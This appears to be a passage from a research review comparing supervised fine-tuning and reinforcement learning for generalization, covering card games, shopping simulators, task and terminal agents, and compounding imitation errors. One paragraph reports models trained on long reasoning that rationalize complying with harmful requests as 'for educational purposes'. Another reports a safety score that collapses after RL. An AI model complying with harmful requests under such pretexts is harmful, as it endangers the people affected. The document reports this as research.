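The arithmetic game is Countdown, a close relative of the game of 24. It contains no science or programming, but its solutions show how to try something, check it and backtrack. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned these procedures and used them elsewhere. Training on the short human solutions, which sometimes skip steps, made the model worse at everything in the table. A researcher who used only that dataset would conclude that SFT doesn't generalize.

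Less able models gained less from the same data. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion ones improved less, and the 1.7-billion one gained little or got worse on every benchmark. It kept writing long answers, but they didn't help it much. Some of the shopping models are just as small, so they may also learn little from Claude's rationales beyond their style.

SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same model, problems and number of updates. Results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't take this as proof that SFT is better, since the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to its reward. SFT also had the advantage of training on solutions from a larger model.

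These results contradict Chu and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because Ren and colleagues test models on a new subject rather than under new rules. Nothing in a mathematics solution conflicts with writing good code, but a model that always counts a king as 10 gets the new card game wrong. More training on the old rule could strengthen the habit that causes this error.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, look instead at the difficulty of the training examples. GRPO learns only from prompts that produce both successes and failures, so it concentrates on examples of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on all of them. The researchers suspected that the hardest examples were making SFT generalize worse.

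Vision-language models, which take both images and text, answered each training question eight times. A question was easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. Separate SFT runs then used equal amounts of easy, medium or hard examples. For a 7-billion-parameter model that classified photographs, hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic renditions of the same objects. Medium examples raised the two scores by 7.3 and 1.4 points. The hard examples also produced the largest gradients, as expected from the $1/p$ factor in SFT's gradient.

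Leaving the hard examples out of SFT closed the gap with RL. Averaged over four out-of-distribution tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% with ordinary SFT, 59.5% with GRPO and 62.1% with SFT on easy and medium examples. The result is less clear when training updates all the weights instead of a small added set. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 35.0% on artistic renditions with ordinary SFT, 50.6% with GRPO and 45.0% with SFT on medium examples.

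The OOD tests in this study use new kinds of images and descriptions, so they don't show whether easier data would help with new rules. Filtering out hard examples would also be risky for a shopping model. By the earlier estimate for Shop-R1's SFT model, about two-thirds of clicks and almost three-quarters of searches would count as hard, but almost no terminations would, so the filtered data would mostly teach the model when people leave. Many steps are hard because people are unpredictable, and a simulator trained without those steps will make its shoppers too regular.

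### Following the model through training

Chu and colleagues' main comparison is between models at the end of training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, instead tested many checkpoints from the same card game. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. An earlier paper from the same group, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, gives the figures:

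| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion parameters | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

RL recovered most of the performance lost during late SFT but didn't beat the best SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues therefore propose "SFT forgets, RL recovers" as a better summary than the original slogan.

An early peak makes sense if success under the new rule requires two things. The model has to use the new card values, and it has to find a formula that works:

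$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{new values}) \times P(\text{formula works} \mid \text{new values}).$$

As a made-up example, suppose an early checkpoint uses the new values on 90% of hands and finds a formula on 20% of those, so it succeeds on 18% of all hands. If a later checkpoint uses the new values on only 15% of hands but finds a formula on 60% of those, its score is 9%, even though its arithmetic is much better. Jin and colleagues describe this combination in their own runs, where the model's arithmetic was improving while it was beginning to lose its ability to apply the new values.

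The size of these effects is uncertain. With 234 hands, one score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so Qwen's fall from 19.7% to 17.1%, a difference of six hands, could easily be chance. Choosing the best of many noisy checkpoints also favors those that scored high by chance, which makes the peak harder for RL to surpass. A developer can't find that peak from the ordinary training and test losses, because they keep improving after it.

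How much SFT the model has had before RL also matters. Jin and colleagues started GRPO from 16 points in Qwen's SFT run. Grouping these by whether RL helped gives the following averages:

| SFT checkpoints | Old rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 25.8% | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| 400 to 1,100 | 41.7% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 62.9% | 15.1% | 9.6% |

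RL raised the score when it started from any of the eight middle checkpoints and lowered it when it started from any other. Before RL, the late checkpoints did about as well under the new rule as the middle ones, so their scores did not yet show the harm from too much SFT. Llama showed a similar pattern, recovering only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. Chu and colleagues also found that RL could not rescue a navigation model whose accuracy under the new rule had fallen below 1%, and the model kept using the old commands.

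Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the reward signal. In the Llama runs, RL worked when the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the old rule, which gave a reasonable mix of correct and incorrect attempts. That fits the early failures well, but the late ones also have a simpler explanation. RL used the old rule too, so once a model always counts a king as 10, the reward never penalizes the habit.

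Jin and colleagues also looked for the change in the models' weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into directions and the strength of each direction. Restoring the earlier strengths made hardly any difference, but restoring some of the earlier directions brought back part of Llama's lost accuracy. Qwen changed less. This helps locate the forgetting, but it doesn't explain why SFT and RL differ, since the directions rotated by nearly the same amount under both in the one layer for which the rotation is plotted.

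A broader experiment makes "recovery" look more complicated. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on long mathematical reasoning with SFT and then on mathematics problems with RL. They tested it on six benchmarks outside mathematics, including these four:

| Benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 61.4% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| Truthfulness | 67.0% | 59.5% | 65.2% |
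| Safety | 74.5% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Broad knowledge | 67.1% | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Average of all six | 55.3% | 51.1% | 54.6% |

The model performed best before any SFT, so there was no early peak here. The average recovered most of its loss, but partly because the model ended up better at broad knowledge than it was originally. Instruction following, which had fallen the most and matters most when rules change, hardly recovered.

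### Why RL tends to forget less

Suppose one model reads the value of a king from the prompt and another always uses 10. If a king always counts as 10 during training, the two models can give identical answers. They then have the same likelihood under SFT and the same expected reward under RL, so neither objective favors the model that reads the rule. If RL better preserves the ability to read the rule, the reason must be how each method changes the model during training.

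In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that RL stays closer to the original model than SFT does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared SFT with GRPO at similar performance on the new task. GRPO used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. Models trained with GRPO hardly changed in their scores on unrelated older tasks, while those trained with SFT got worse on the older tasks as they improved on the new one.

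To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a task small enough to train to completion. They trained a simple network to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was correct for an image of an 8. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. The KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

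Suppose the original network, given an image of an 8, assigns 40% to "8", 19% to "6", 1% to "0" and 40% to "3", and every answer except "3" counts as correct. The nearest distribution with only correct answers drops the "3" and rescales the rest to 67%, 32% and 2%. Its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. SFT on labels that are always "0" would be equally correct, but the divergence would be $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$. RL samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so it tends toward the nearby solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for success-or-failure rewards under certain conditions.

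If forgetting depends on how close the training labels are to the model's own answers, SFT on close labels should also cause little forgetting. In the digit task, the researchers calculated the closest correct labels, and SFT on them caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

They also separated two features of RL, learning from the model's own outputs and learning from failures as well as successes. On the science questions, a method that used only the model's own successes behaved like GRPO, while a method that used successes and failures from other sources behaved like SFT. The important feature was therefore the use of the model's own outputs, known as on-policy data.

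Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown. To measure forgetting, they tested each model on the other tasks, plus mathematics and safety. SFT forgot more than GRPO across models and tasks. A learning rate ten times smaller reduced the forgetting, but the model learned less, even with more passes over the data. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following, so the explicit penalty isn't the main reason RL forgets less.

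The two studies conflict on one point. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers generated by the original model caused considerably more forgetting than GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues' argument implies that it should cause very little, because these answers come from the closest correct distribution. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that SFT on a fixed set of samples fits those particular samples, not the distribution behind them. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially. This also takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step.

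A model can still forget a great deal during RL. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 400 steps without SFT, its safety score fell from 74.5% to 6.5% and its science test score from 33.9% to 15.2%. On-policy data keeps each update close to the current model, but many small updates can add up to a large change, particularly if the reward signal is poor.

SFT can also damage one ability while it improves another. In Ren and colleagues' study, training on long mathematical solutions improved models' reasoning but also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models often rationalized complying, for example by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes". Such rationalizations appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, and 6.3% before training.

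### Keeping an old ability and learning a new rule

Ren et al. distinguish between retaining old abilities and acquiring new ones. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. measure retention, and neither team changes the rules of the task the model has just learned.

Their results are relevant to changed rules because following instructions in a prompt is an ability the model already had. They can explain why further SFT reduced accuracy in text navigation from 80.8% to 1.3%, but not why RL instead raised it to 91.8%. To improve, the model probably had to get better at something that both sets of commands require, such as recognizing when to turn.

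Lin and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of staying close to the original model from the effect of varied examples fairly well. They added a penalty to SFT that kept the weights close to those of the original model. With the strongest penalty, the Llama model solved between 48% and 67% of Sokoban puzzles with renamed commands, up from zero. But its score with the old names fell from 92% to 77%, and it got no better at the hardest puzzles. SFT with varied rules reached between 85% and 91% on the renamed commands and 91% on the old ones. The penalty preserved some of the model's ability to follow instructions, but varied examples preserved more of it and lowered the score with the old names less.

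The KL explanation is also incomplete. The model that reads the king's value and the model that always uses 10 give the same answers on the training prompts, so on those prompts they are equally far from the original model, and a preference for small divergence doesn't favor either one. The link between small divergence and good retention is empirical, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism behind it.

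Closeness to the starting model also doesn't explain recovery, because RL after SFT starts from the SFT model, and staying close to it would preserve the damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps because it rewards every correct formula, while SFT makes all formulas but the recorded one less likely. That is plausible for a card game with several solutions. In shopping, RL rewards only the recorded action or something very similar, so the same benefit could apply only to the rationale.

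The rationale is also probably where SFT changes a shopping model's behavior most, since the model has to imitate Claude's wording at every step. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the model could instead write several rationales of its own for each step. SFT could then use those that led to the shopper's real action, with a new set for each pass over the data. This should reduce forgetting, but it would supply no examples for steps on which the model never succeeds, which include most clicks and searches. Those steps would still need rationales from another source.

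## New sessions, new users and new environments

A model can fail even under familiar rules because the visit, the person, the website or the purpose is new. Most shopping studies test new visits by people who may already be in the training data, so they give little evidence about new users and even less about new sites. Much of the evidence on new environments comes from agents that complete tasks.

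### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose a model trained on Amazon sessions has to predict the next step of the shopper who searched for "disney gift". In the easiest case, only the session is new. The model has trained on this person's other visits, so it may have learned that they often search again or rarely buy. If the user is new, the model knows Amazon's pages but not this person's habits. If the site is new, the shopper is visiting a store with different pages, buttons and element names. If the kind of task is new, the person might be booking a doctor's appointment, and the usual shopping sequence of search, comparison and purchase no longer helps the model predict the next step.

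The shopping experiments differ in what they hold out. In one of them, *SIMTRACE*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on real sessions from OPeRA, on synthetic sessions from other shops, or on both.

| Experiment | Test data | Same users in training? | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, ShopCART | Whole sessions | Probably | Sessions |
| Zhang and colleagues, Shop-R1 | 1,879 steps | Not stated | At least the steps |
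| Wang and colleagues, Customer-R1 | 902 steps | Not stated | At least the steps |
| Lu, Xie and colleagues, with real sessions | OPeRA test set | Not stated | Probably the sessions |
| Lu, Xie and colleagues, synthetic sessions only | OPeRA test set | Almost certainly not | Site and users |

The training and test data are likely to share users unless researchers prevent it. ShopCART has about nine sessions per user, and the filtered OPeRA data has about eleven. If researchers pick test sessions at random, practically every regular shopper in the test set will also be in the training data. Holding out whole users would avoid this, but OPeRA has only 49 users, so a test set with 15% of its data, as in Customer-R1, would cover seven or eight people.

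### What a shopper's profile adds

Customer-R1's personas should help the model adapt to a particular shopper. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. They trained a version without personas, and they gave the model personas that belonged to other people. These are the results after SFT and RL:

| Persona in the prompt | Exact match | Macro-F1 for action types | Session outcome, weighted F1 |
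|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper's own | 39.58% | 78.50% | 79.45% |
| None | 37.80% | 66.67% | 59.73% |
| Another person's | 28.94% | 38.88% | 48.41% |

Without personas, the model got 16 fewer of the 902 steps exactly right, a difference that could easily be chance. Its session-outcome score also fell by almost 20 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, even with fewer than about 100 test sessions. With another person's persona, the model got 96 fewer steps right than with the correct persona.

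Wang and colleagues conclude that personas move the model from an average shopper's behavior to a specific user's. That may be true, but if the same 49 people are in the training and test data, the model could also associate each persona's distinctive text with one person's habits, without learning how price sensitivity or personality affects shopping.

Knowing which user a session belongs to could help a model predict how it ends. In the filtered OPeRA data, about 60% of sessions end with a purchase click. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the users buy in 90% of their sessions and the other half in 30%. Always predicting a purchase would be right 60% of the time, while predicting each user's usual outcome would be right 80% of the time. The second method would not work for new users, because their usual outcome is unknown.

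The test with swapped personas can't distinguish these explanations, because the wrong persona would mislead the model in either case. It does show that the model depends heavily on the persona text, even though the prompt includes the instruction "DO NOT RELY ON IT." Another person's age or brand preferences shouldn't make it much harder to recognize that a shopper is about to type a query, since the page and the history are unchanged. Yet macro-F1 fell to 38.88%, not far above the 31% that a model would score by always clicking.

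Some of the damage may come from the contradiction between the persona and the history. The researchers probably swapped the personas only at test time, in which case the model had trained only on personas that matched the history. The version without personas had learned to do the task without them, so it is the better baseline for estimating how much a correct persona helps.

Prompted models, which can't have learned these shoppers' habits from the training sessions, benefit less from the persona. Adding it lowered the untrained Qwen model's exact-match score but raised its session-outcome score from 35.88% to 41.11%. This fits the name-tag explanation, but it also fits Wang and colleagues' view that a model needs training to use a long persona.

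A better test would hold out whole users and give one version of the model an arbitrary code, such as "user 17", in place of each persona. If the code worked as well as the persona for users seen in training, the persona's content would add little for them. The code wouldn't help with new users, so any benefit they got from a real persona would have to come from its content.

### Synthetic sessions from other shops

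Small shops may not have enough visitors to train a simulator. SimTrace tries to solve this by turning simple activity logs into detailed synthetic sessions. It first removes identifying information from real logs. A coding agent then builds a working copy of the shop's website. A language model moves through the copy, following the general course of a real session and writing a rationale for each action. A final check rejects actions that are impossible, unrealistic or inconsistent with the original session. The resulting dataset has 1,513 sessions from five simulated stores.

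Lu, Xie and colleagues tested whether these synthetic sessions help when real data is scarce. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 50 OPeRA sessions, on synthetic sessions, or on both, and tested it on other OPeRA data. Synthetic sessions alone raised exact match, action-type accuracy and action-type F1 by 11.9 to 20.6 percentage points over the model before fine-tuning. The 50 real sessions alone produced larger gains, and combining the two added another 1.5 to 8.5 points.

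The researchers also report a relative gain of 11.0% from adding synthetic data, but they don't say which of the three scores improved by that amount. A relative gain of 11% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 44.4%, not to 51%. The result shows that synthetic data can help a model with 50 real sessions, but the benefit might be smaller with several hundred.

More than half of the gain in exact match came from predicting a wider range of elements. In 40 test cases, the shopper clicked on a suggested search term. The model trained only on real sessions got none of these right and usually predicted the search field or the search button, which were common in its small training set. The model trained on both real and synthetic sessions got 22 right. It also learned to select a product's scent, an option absent from both training sets, probably because the synthetic data included a similar option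 for flavor.

Synthetic sessions alone were less useful because the source shops differed from Amazon. Their logs mostly recorded actions that opened a new page, so the model had no examples of flipping through product photos or expanding a review. Amazon also had page elements that the other shops lacked. Even similar buttons could work differently. The search button in the source shops opened the search field, so a shopper clicked and then typed, but Amazon's button submitted the query, so the shopper had to type first. The model still clicked first on Amazon.

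When the training and test sessions came from the same shops, synthetic data did about as well as real data at predicting purchases, with F1 scores of 65.5% and 64.4%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 5 points. This result is consistent with the change of site having caused the gap on OPeRA, but it doesn't prove it, because predicting purchases is a coarser task than predicting every click.

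Lu, Xie and colleagues then trained a model with SFT on the synthetic sessions, followed by RL on the 50 real ones. This improved the three scores by 1.7%, 1.8% and 5.0% compared with SFT on the combined data. The comparison is useful because both models learned from the same sessions, although RL used much more computation. RL eliminated invalid JSON, which had made up 1.99% of outputs. More than half of the gain in exact match came from choosing an element in the right part of the page.

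The absolute scores are hard to compare with other OPeRA results because the prompt also includes the shopper's intent. For the synthetic data, the researchers inferred that intent from the session logs. If they did the same for the OPeRA test sessions, the prompt could reveal part of what the model has to predict. All versions would share this advantage, so it matters less for comparisons between them.

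### RL in unfamiliar environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well task agents trained with RL transfer to new environments. It uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving through a grid of rooms). The study has no SFT version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether SFT would transfer less well.

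The first experiment tested transfer to harder tasks in the same environment. A task counted as hard if the untrained 7-billion-parameter model rarely succeeded at it. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised this model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, almost as high as the 81.4% it reached when trained on hard tasks. On SearchQA, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones only from 10.4% to 21.1%, compared with 27.0% for training on hard tasks. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually worked best.

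RL also made the agents take fewer turns. After training on easy tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model's average in BabyAI fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2. Taking fewer turns suits an agent that completes tasks better than one that simulates shoppers.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, with each row showing a model trained in one environment:

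| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 31.2% | 33.6% | 26.6% | 67.0% |
| WebShop | 86.5% | 33.3% | 40.8% | 24.1% | 79.2% |
| SearchQA | 47.1% | 46.1% | 35.3% | 16.8% | 80.3% |
| TextCraft | 38.3% | 32.2% | 80.9% | 31.5% | 78.0% |
| ALFWorld | 34.3% | 29.6% | 36.1% | 92.0% | 72.9% |
| BabyAI | 10.3% | 29.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 88.8% |

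On average, training raised the score by 41.5 points in the environment used for training and by 3.4 points in the others. The largest gain in another environment was on WebShop after training on SearchQA. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into WebShop's search bar. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at finding relevant information in the results.

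Xi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to changed interfaces. ALFWorld accepts only valid commands and returns "Nothing happens." for all others, without indicating what to fix. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. The researchers suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model learned to depend on this list, which would explain why its WebShop score fell to 10.3% after training on BabyAI. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

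Small problems with an interface can add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent can't recover from an error. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds on about 90% of tasks. If an unfamiliar interface lowers that to 90% per step, it succeeds on only about 35%. A shopping simulator faces a similar problem if its developers move it to a site that lacks the readable element names it was trained on.

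Training a model in one environment after another worked better than relying on it to transfer to new environments without further training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, compared with 80.9% when trained on TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5% before the TextCraft training to 86.3% after. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as training on a mixture, though performance on ALFWorld and SearchQA sometimes declined along the way.

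Later training could still undo gains in environments where the model had never trained. Training on TextCraft alone raised the WebShop score to 38.3%, but further training on BabyAI lowered it to 23.0%. A developer who checks only the environments used in training would miss this loss.

### New tasks in a familiar terminal

Transfer can be much stronger when the tasks change but the interface stays the same. Terminal agents type commands into a computer's command line and read the output. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SFT and then RL. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 5.7% to 12.5% after SFT and to 19.4% after RL.

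Another experiment varied how many of eight subject areas the RL stage included and tested each model on about 300 other tasks. The SFT model solved 32.3% of them. RL in all eight areas raised this to 53.9%, and RL in only two, debugging and systems, raised it to 49.2%. The six areas left out of that RL run improved by 11 to 25 points. Some areas had very few test tasks, so the gains in individual areas are uncertain, but the overall improvement is large.

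The SFT stage had already covered a wide range of terminal work, so the omitted areas were new only to RL. Yao and colleagues propose that SFT teaches individual skills, such as running tests or installing software, while RL teaches the agent when and how to combine them. They compared 60 skills across tasks before and after RL. Skills that had appeared together still tended to do so (a correlation of 0.83), but which tasks called for similar skills changed much more (0.27). Two runs of the same model would also differ somewhat, so RL may not account for all of that change.

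A classifier that predicted success from an agent's behaviors, such as repeating commands or checking results, ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74% of the time after RL. A classifier that used only which skills were present did so about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the presence of a skill doesn't show how well the agent used it, so this difference doesn't establish that skills matter less than behaviors.

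A behavior that predicts success may not cause it. When Yao and colleagues rewarded agents for checking their work before finishing, the agents checked more often but did no better overall. But penalizing repeated commands that produced similar output reduced repetition and improved performance.

Yao and colleagues compared two SFT datasets of about 13,600 sessions, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a broad range. The two models scored about the same after SFT, but the one trained on the broader dataset did substantially better after RL.

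### Learning to predict what happens next

SFT usually trains agents, including the shopping models, on what they write but not on the results that follow. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested whether terminal agents benefit from also learning to predict the terminal's output. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same 50,000 sessions, with and without this added prediction, then used the same RL procedure for both versions.

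The table gives success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a code-editing test that neither training stage used. In the 16-attempt results, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Model | SFT targets | Terminal, 1 attempt: SFT → RL | Terminal, 16 attempts: SFT → RL | Code editing, 1 attempt: SFT → RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Actions | 4.5% → 5.6% | 16.9% → 18.0% | 1.4% → 9.7% |
| 4B | Actions and output | 4.4% → 7.2% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 1.0% → 13.9% |
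| 8B | Actions | 9.2% → 12.3% | 24.7% → 23.6% | 3.9% → 12.7% |
| 8B | Actions and output | 7.9% → 11.0% | 22.5% → 27.0% | 4.4% → 14.2% |

Predicting the output made little difference to the 4-billion-parameter model right after SFT, but the model improved more during RL. The 8-billion-parameter model remained less reliable on a single attempt at the terminal tasks but solved more of them in 16 attempts (24 of 89, compared with 21). The advantage also extended to code editing, most clearly in the smaller model. The reported error margins cover variation between attempts, not between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

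Training only on actions made the models worse than the originals at predicting what a command would do. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues think that preserving this knowledge gives RL a better starting point. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on both actions and command outputs also changed less during RL and kept more variety in its commands. Raising the action-only model's sampling temperature to match that variety did not close the gap between the two, so extra randomness doesn't explain the result. Training on outputs first and actions afterwards didn't bring the same benefit.

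Shopping models might benefit from predicting the next page, but they would need a different balance. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p_i}{|A| + \lambda |O|},$$

where $A$ contains the tokens the agent writes, $O$ contains the observation tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability of each token given everything before it. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, with observations making up about 45% of the tokens. If a shopping step had an 80-token output and a 10,000-token page, the page would supply over 99% of the terms at that setting. Reducing its share to 45% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0065. Much of the page would also be menus or search results that depend on the shop's database, so it's unclear how much predicting it would teach the model about shoppers.

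### SFT and RL in developers' agents

In recent technical reports, developers use SFT first and RL second. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes SFT for Xiaomi's phone agent on 1.2 million recorded steps and 4.4 million examples about screen elements. A first RL stage then uses about 400,000 further steps to correct individual responses. In a second RL stage, the agent attempts several thousand complete tasks and is rewarded for the outcome. The developers order the stages from frequent to sparse feedback.

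In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a similar sequence for an agent that operates desktop computers. They ran three rounds of SFT on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, starting from the original model each time and adding data aimed at the previous version's weaknesses. The final round used about 115,000 tasks. When the gains from SFT began to level off, they switched to RL on about 12,000 tasks. RL added roughly 15 points on each of two difficult benchmarks, bringing the scores to 36.9% on OSWorld 2.0 and 25.0% on Agents' Last Exam.

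As with the shopping models, part of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from RL itself. Yu and colleagues don't report a version trained with RL alone or one that used the same extra computation for SFT. Xiaomi also changed the data at each stage and reports results only for the final agent.

Results on new environments have a similar problem, because the environments may not be new to the agent. Xiaomi's agent completed 72.0% of tasks on RealMobile, the company's test on physical phones, compared with 21.0% for UI-Venus-1.5-30B. The two scored almost the same on AndroidWorld, a simulated test (78.9% and 77.6%). But Xiaomi had collected training data on physical phones with 100 popular apps, which probably include many of the 14 apps in RealMobile. Its agent may therefore have faced new tasks in familiar apps, while competitors faced unfamiliar ones. CUA-Master's gains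 on Windows and macOS call for the same caution, because its training infrastructure included both systems.

Developers have practical reasons not to separate the stages, since they usually want the best final agent and a fair comparison would mean repeating expensive training runs. Yu and colleagues used 128 high-end GPUs and had the agent practice in real virtual machines. They could still run a limited test by training two copies of the last SFT checkpoint on the same 12,000 tasks, with equal computation for each. One copy would learn through RL and the other through SFT on its own successful attempts. The difference between them would be a much better estimate of what RL itself contributed.

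## Repeat tests and simulations of whole sessions

Most accuracy figures for shopping models come from tests that supply the logged history at each step, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one. A company that wants to test a page design needs a free-running simulation, in which the model continues from its own actions. If the model opens a gift card when the real shopper searched again, it must then act on a product page that the shopper never visited. Two research teams have run these simulations with Shop-R1, Customer-R1 and models trained by SFT alone. RL on single steps did not reliably make the sessions more realistic. Some simulated shoppers left at once, and others hardly ever left.

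### How errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's errors can compound. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step when it is in situations that the expert would reach. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets everything wrong from then on. An error at step $t$ of a $T$-step session then spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

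$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The number of bad steps grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the session. With an error rate of 1%, it is 0.55 in a session of 10 steps and 2.1 in a session of 20. If errors did not spread, it would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The formula is of little direct use for shopping models because their error rates are so high. With a 60% error rate over ten steps, it gives an upper bound of 33 bad steps, which is more than the session contains. Exact-match accuracy also measures the wrong kind of error here. A model that perfectly copied a 60/30/10 split between clicking, searching and leaving would choose a different action from the logged one 54% of the time, but its sessions would look just like real ones.

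The difference between the model's probabilities and people's builds up over a session. If people have a 10% chance of leaving at every step, their sessions average ten steps. A model with a 5% chance of leaving is only five percentage points off at each step, but its sessions average twenty steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator first learns from the expert's sessions. Then it runs by itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the imitator reached. The imitator trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now refers to situations that the imitator reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes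 over afterwards, so it is small when the expert can recover quickly.

DAgger is hard to apply to shopping logs because it needs an expert who can say what they would do in new situations. For example, the "disney gift" shopper would have to say what they would have done on a product page they never opened. The existing logs don't contain such answers, though researchers could ask volunteers to take over from a simulated session.

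Later theory is kinder to SFT. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Adding up this loss over a session gives the negative log-probability of all the expert's actions in it, so training fits the distribution of whole sessions. With $n$ recorded sessions and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, they show that

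$$D_H^2(P_{\text{model}}, P_{\text{expert}}) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and each $P$ is a distribution over whole sessions. The bound has no separate factor for session length.

If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the amount of data needed to keep the model's total performance over a session within a fixed margin of the expert's grows with the session length $T$ instead of $T^2$. This assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert's choices vary, as shoppers' do, the amount can still grow with $T^2$, so sessions twice as long could take four times as much data. Foster and colleagues prove that questioning the expert during training can't improve on this without further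 assumptions.

Their main results also assume that the model can represent the expert's behavior exactly. A small model that receives a shortened history probably can't. The theory therefore supports SFT as an objective for simulating sessions, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular shopping model will simulate them well.

### RL that never takes a second step

Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use RL, which trains a model on its own outputs, but they apply it to one step at a time and always start from the shopper's real history. The model never has to continue from its own wrong click, so this training doesn't address the problem.

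Tang and colleagues explain that once the model takes an action the shopper didn't take, the log doesn't contain the resulting page. RL on whole sessions therefore needs a working shop or a reconstruction of one.

One-step RL can make free-running sessions worse, because an exact-match reward favors the most common action at each step. If 10% of shoppers leave at each step, the model earns more reward by always predicting that the shopper stays, so the simulated session never ends. If leaving is the most common first action, the session ends immediately.

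### Comparing sessions without expecting a replay

A simulator is unlikely to reproduce a particular visit exactly. Customer-R1's best accuracy is 39.58% per step. If ten steps were independent, the model would match all of them with probability $0.3958^{10}$, or about once in 10,600 sessions. Even a perfect copy of the 60/30/10 split would match ten such steps only about once in 2,400 sessions.

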